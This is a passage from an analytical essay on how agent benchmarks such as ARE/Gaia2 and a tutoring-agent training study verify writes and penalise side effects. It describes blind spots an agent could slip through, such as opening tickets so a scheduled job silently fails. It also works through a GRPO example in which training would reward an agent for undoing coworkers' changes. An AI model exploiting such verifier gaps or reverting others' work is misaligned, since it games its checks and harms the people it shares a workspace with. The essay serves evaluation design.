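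*ARE* also argues that checking the writes is equivalent to comparing the actual and the correct state after every write. For example, if an agent puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it, the log shows the mistake but a comparison of final states does not. The equivalence holds only if the agent's writes alone determine the state. If a warehouse prints its shipping labels at six o'clock, an address correction at 5:59 is the same write as one at 6:01, but only the first changes the label. The timing check catches this difference only if the annotator set a time limit.

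The verifier also assumes that no two different writes are equally good. An agent that contacts a friend through the Messages app fails if the annotator recorded using the Chats app. A benchmark scenario's author can prevent this by stating the user's preference. If the same rule were used as a side-effect penalty, it would penalize an agent for any reasonable choice missing from the record.

### What the log misses

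A log of writes records what each actor did, but not whether one actor's action led to another's. If the help-desk task calls for the tidying request, the log lists the agent's one expected message and the coworker's 12 deletions. Gaia2's language-model judge would probably flag a message that asked for the wrong thing. But if the message looked fine and the coworker misread it, the agent's writes would not show the loss.

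ARE does record some of these connections. An event can depend on earlier events, and in some Gaia2 scenarios a friend replies to the agent's message by proposing a different time. The reply is an environment event, but it wouldn't have happened without the agent. Because the scenario's author set up the dependency in advance, a designer could trace the reply back to the agent's message. If a language model generated the friend's actions instead, the designer would have only the order of events as evidence.

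In Gaia2's multi-agent scenarios, a separate agent runs each app, and the main agent has to ask it to do things. The result can depend heavily on these app agents. When Meta's researchers replaced the app agents' model, Llama 4 Maverick, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 and left the main agent unchanged, the success rate roughly doubled from 8.5%. The verifier still compares the resulting writes with the original recorded solution, so in effect it scores all the agents together.

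Events that fail to happen are harder to find. In the help-desk example, the verifier catches the meddling agent because switching off the job is a write. Suppose instead that the nightly job skips any ticket that someone has open, and an agent opens all 40 old tickets to look something up and leaves them open. The verifier ignores this because opening a ticket is a read. The job runs on schedule, finds nothing to archive, and the log shows no changed rows from the job. The agent passes with no extra writes, although a comparison with the do-nothing run would show 40 differing rows.

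A designer who expects the job to archive 40 tickets can add a check for that. ARE supports "validation events", which stop a scenario if something hasn't happened by a deadline, for example if the agent hasn't booked a ride within 30 seconds. This also requires the designer to predict the night's events by hand, and it catches only the omissions the designer listed.

ARE already has most of what a do-nothing run needs. The environment's events repeat exactly given the same starting state and seed, so a designer could run a scenario once with the agent idle and compare that run with the agent's. The designer would have to match the two runs by clock time, which in ARE's default mode includes the time the model spends generating its answers. ARE also has a mode in which every action takes one second, which would make the steps of the two runs easy to line up. The choice of mode can change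 scores. On Gaia2's timed tasks, GPT-5 with high reasoning solved none in the default mode and 34.4% with one-second actions.

### Training with these comparisons

These benchmarks measure how agents behave when tested, not what they would learn if trained with the same scoring rule as their reward. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language-model agent with a side-effect penalty under two or more reference states and compare the results. The examples that Marklund and colleagues cite in their 2026 summary of side-effects research date from 2017 to 2020.

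The closest experiment is by Wang and colleagues, who trained a tutoring agent with a reward that depends on what the agent changes. The agent manages a student's course files, practice records, reminders and a profile of what the student has mastered. In one example, a student asks for help with conditional probability. The agent writes a good handout but also logs a learning event, and the software automatically updates the student's profile even though the student has submitted no work.

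Wang and colleagues save a copy of the workspace before the run, after every tool call and at the end. The reward is

reward = (1 − C) · (0.35 · T + 0.35 · P + 0.30 · J)

T is the share of required changes the agent made. P is the share of procedural rules it followed, such as reading a file before revising it. J is a language model's score for teaching quality. C is 1 if the agent did something forbidden, such as changing a protected file or recording the same attempt twice, and 0 otherwise. A single forbidden action therefore reduces the reward to zero, even if the lesson was good.

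A plain comparison of the copies would penalize the agent for the software's automatic updates, such as the timestamps and links that change in the profile when the agent correctly logs a student's work. The researchers therefore rerun the software's update rules on the saved copies to work out what the profile should contain, and attribute only the remaining differences to the agent. The help desk's designer could do the same for the nightly job by running its code on the saved tickets with its original settings, which would reveal the 40 tickets that the meddling agent left unarchived. This method works for jobs with fixed rules, but a coworker played by a language model has no such rules to rerun.

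Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, was trained on 1,000 tasks and tested three times on each of 60 others. Before training, 169 of the 180 test runs passed on the quality of the teaching, but 77 of those failed because of what the agent changed or the order in which it worked. With training, the share of runs that passed on every measure, weighted by type of task, rose from 51.47% to 80.74%, and the number that failed a required check on the workspace fell from 63 to 1.

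The agent learned to leave the student's profile alone more easily than it learned which parts to update. On requests for an explanation, which call for no changes to the profile, its successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 runs after training. On feedback tasks, where it has to decide from the evidence what to update, it still succeeded in only 12 of 30. Comparing the model before and after training also can't separate the effect of the rule about forbidden changes from that of the rest of the reward.

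The experiment is good evidence that a language model can learn from comparing saved copies to avoid unwanted changes. But the automatic updates occur only in response to the agent's own actions and the simulated student follows a script, so the agent has nobody to obstruct and the experiment provides no evidence about interference.

Two other training methods from 2026 use target states. EnvFactory's reward depends on how closely the agent's calls match a recorded sequence and whether the final databases are equivalent, minus a penalty for long sequences. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks whether the final state contains the required changes and whether the agent told the user what was needed, and it penalizes repeated calls that make no progress. EnvFactory's database comparison would discourage unrelated changes, but neither method penalizes side effects separately.

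A worked example shows why it would be risky to train on these rules in a busy office. Wang and colleagues use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the agent several times on the same task and reinforces the runs that did better than the group's average. Each run gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward of the run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

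Training makes a run's choices more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task.

Suppose we train the help-desk agent this way, with eight runs per task and Agent-Diff's rule as the reward, while the nightly job, the coworker and the customer are also making changes. Seven careful runs all score 0, because each contains 44 changes that no assertion covers. If the eighth run also undoes those changes, it scores 1. Its advantage is about 2.5, and each careful run's is about −0.35, so the model would learn to undo its coworkers' work. If the model never tried this during training, all eight runs would score 0 and it would learn nothing.
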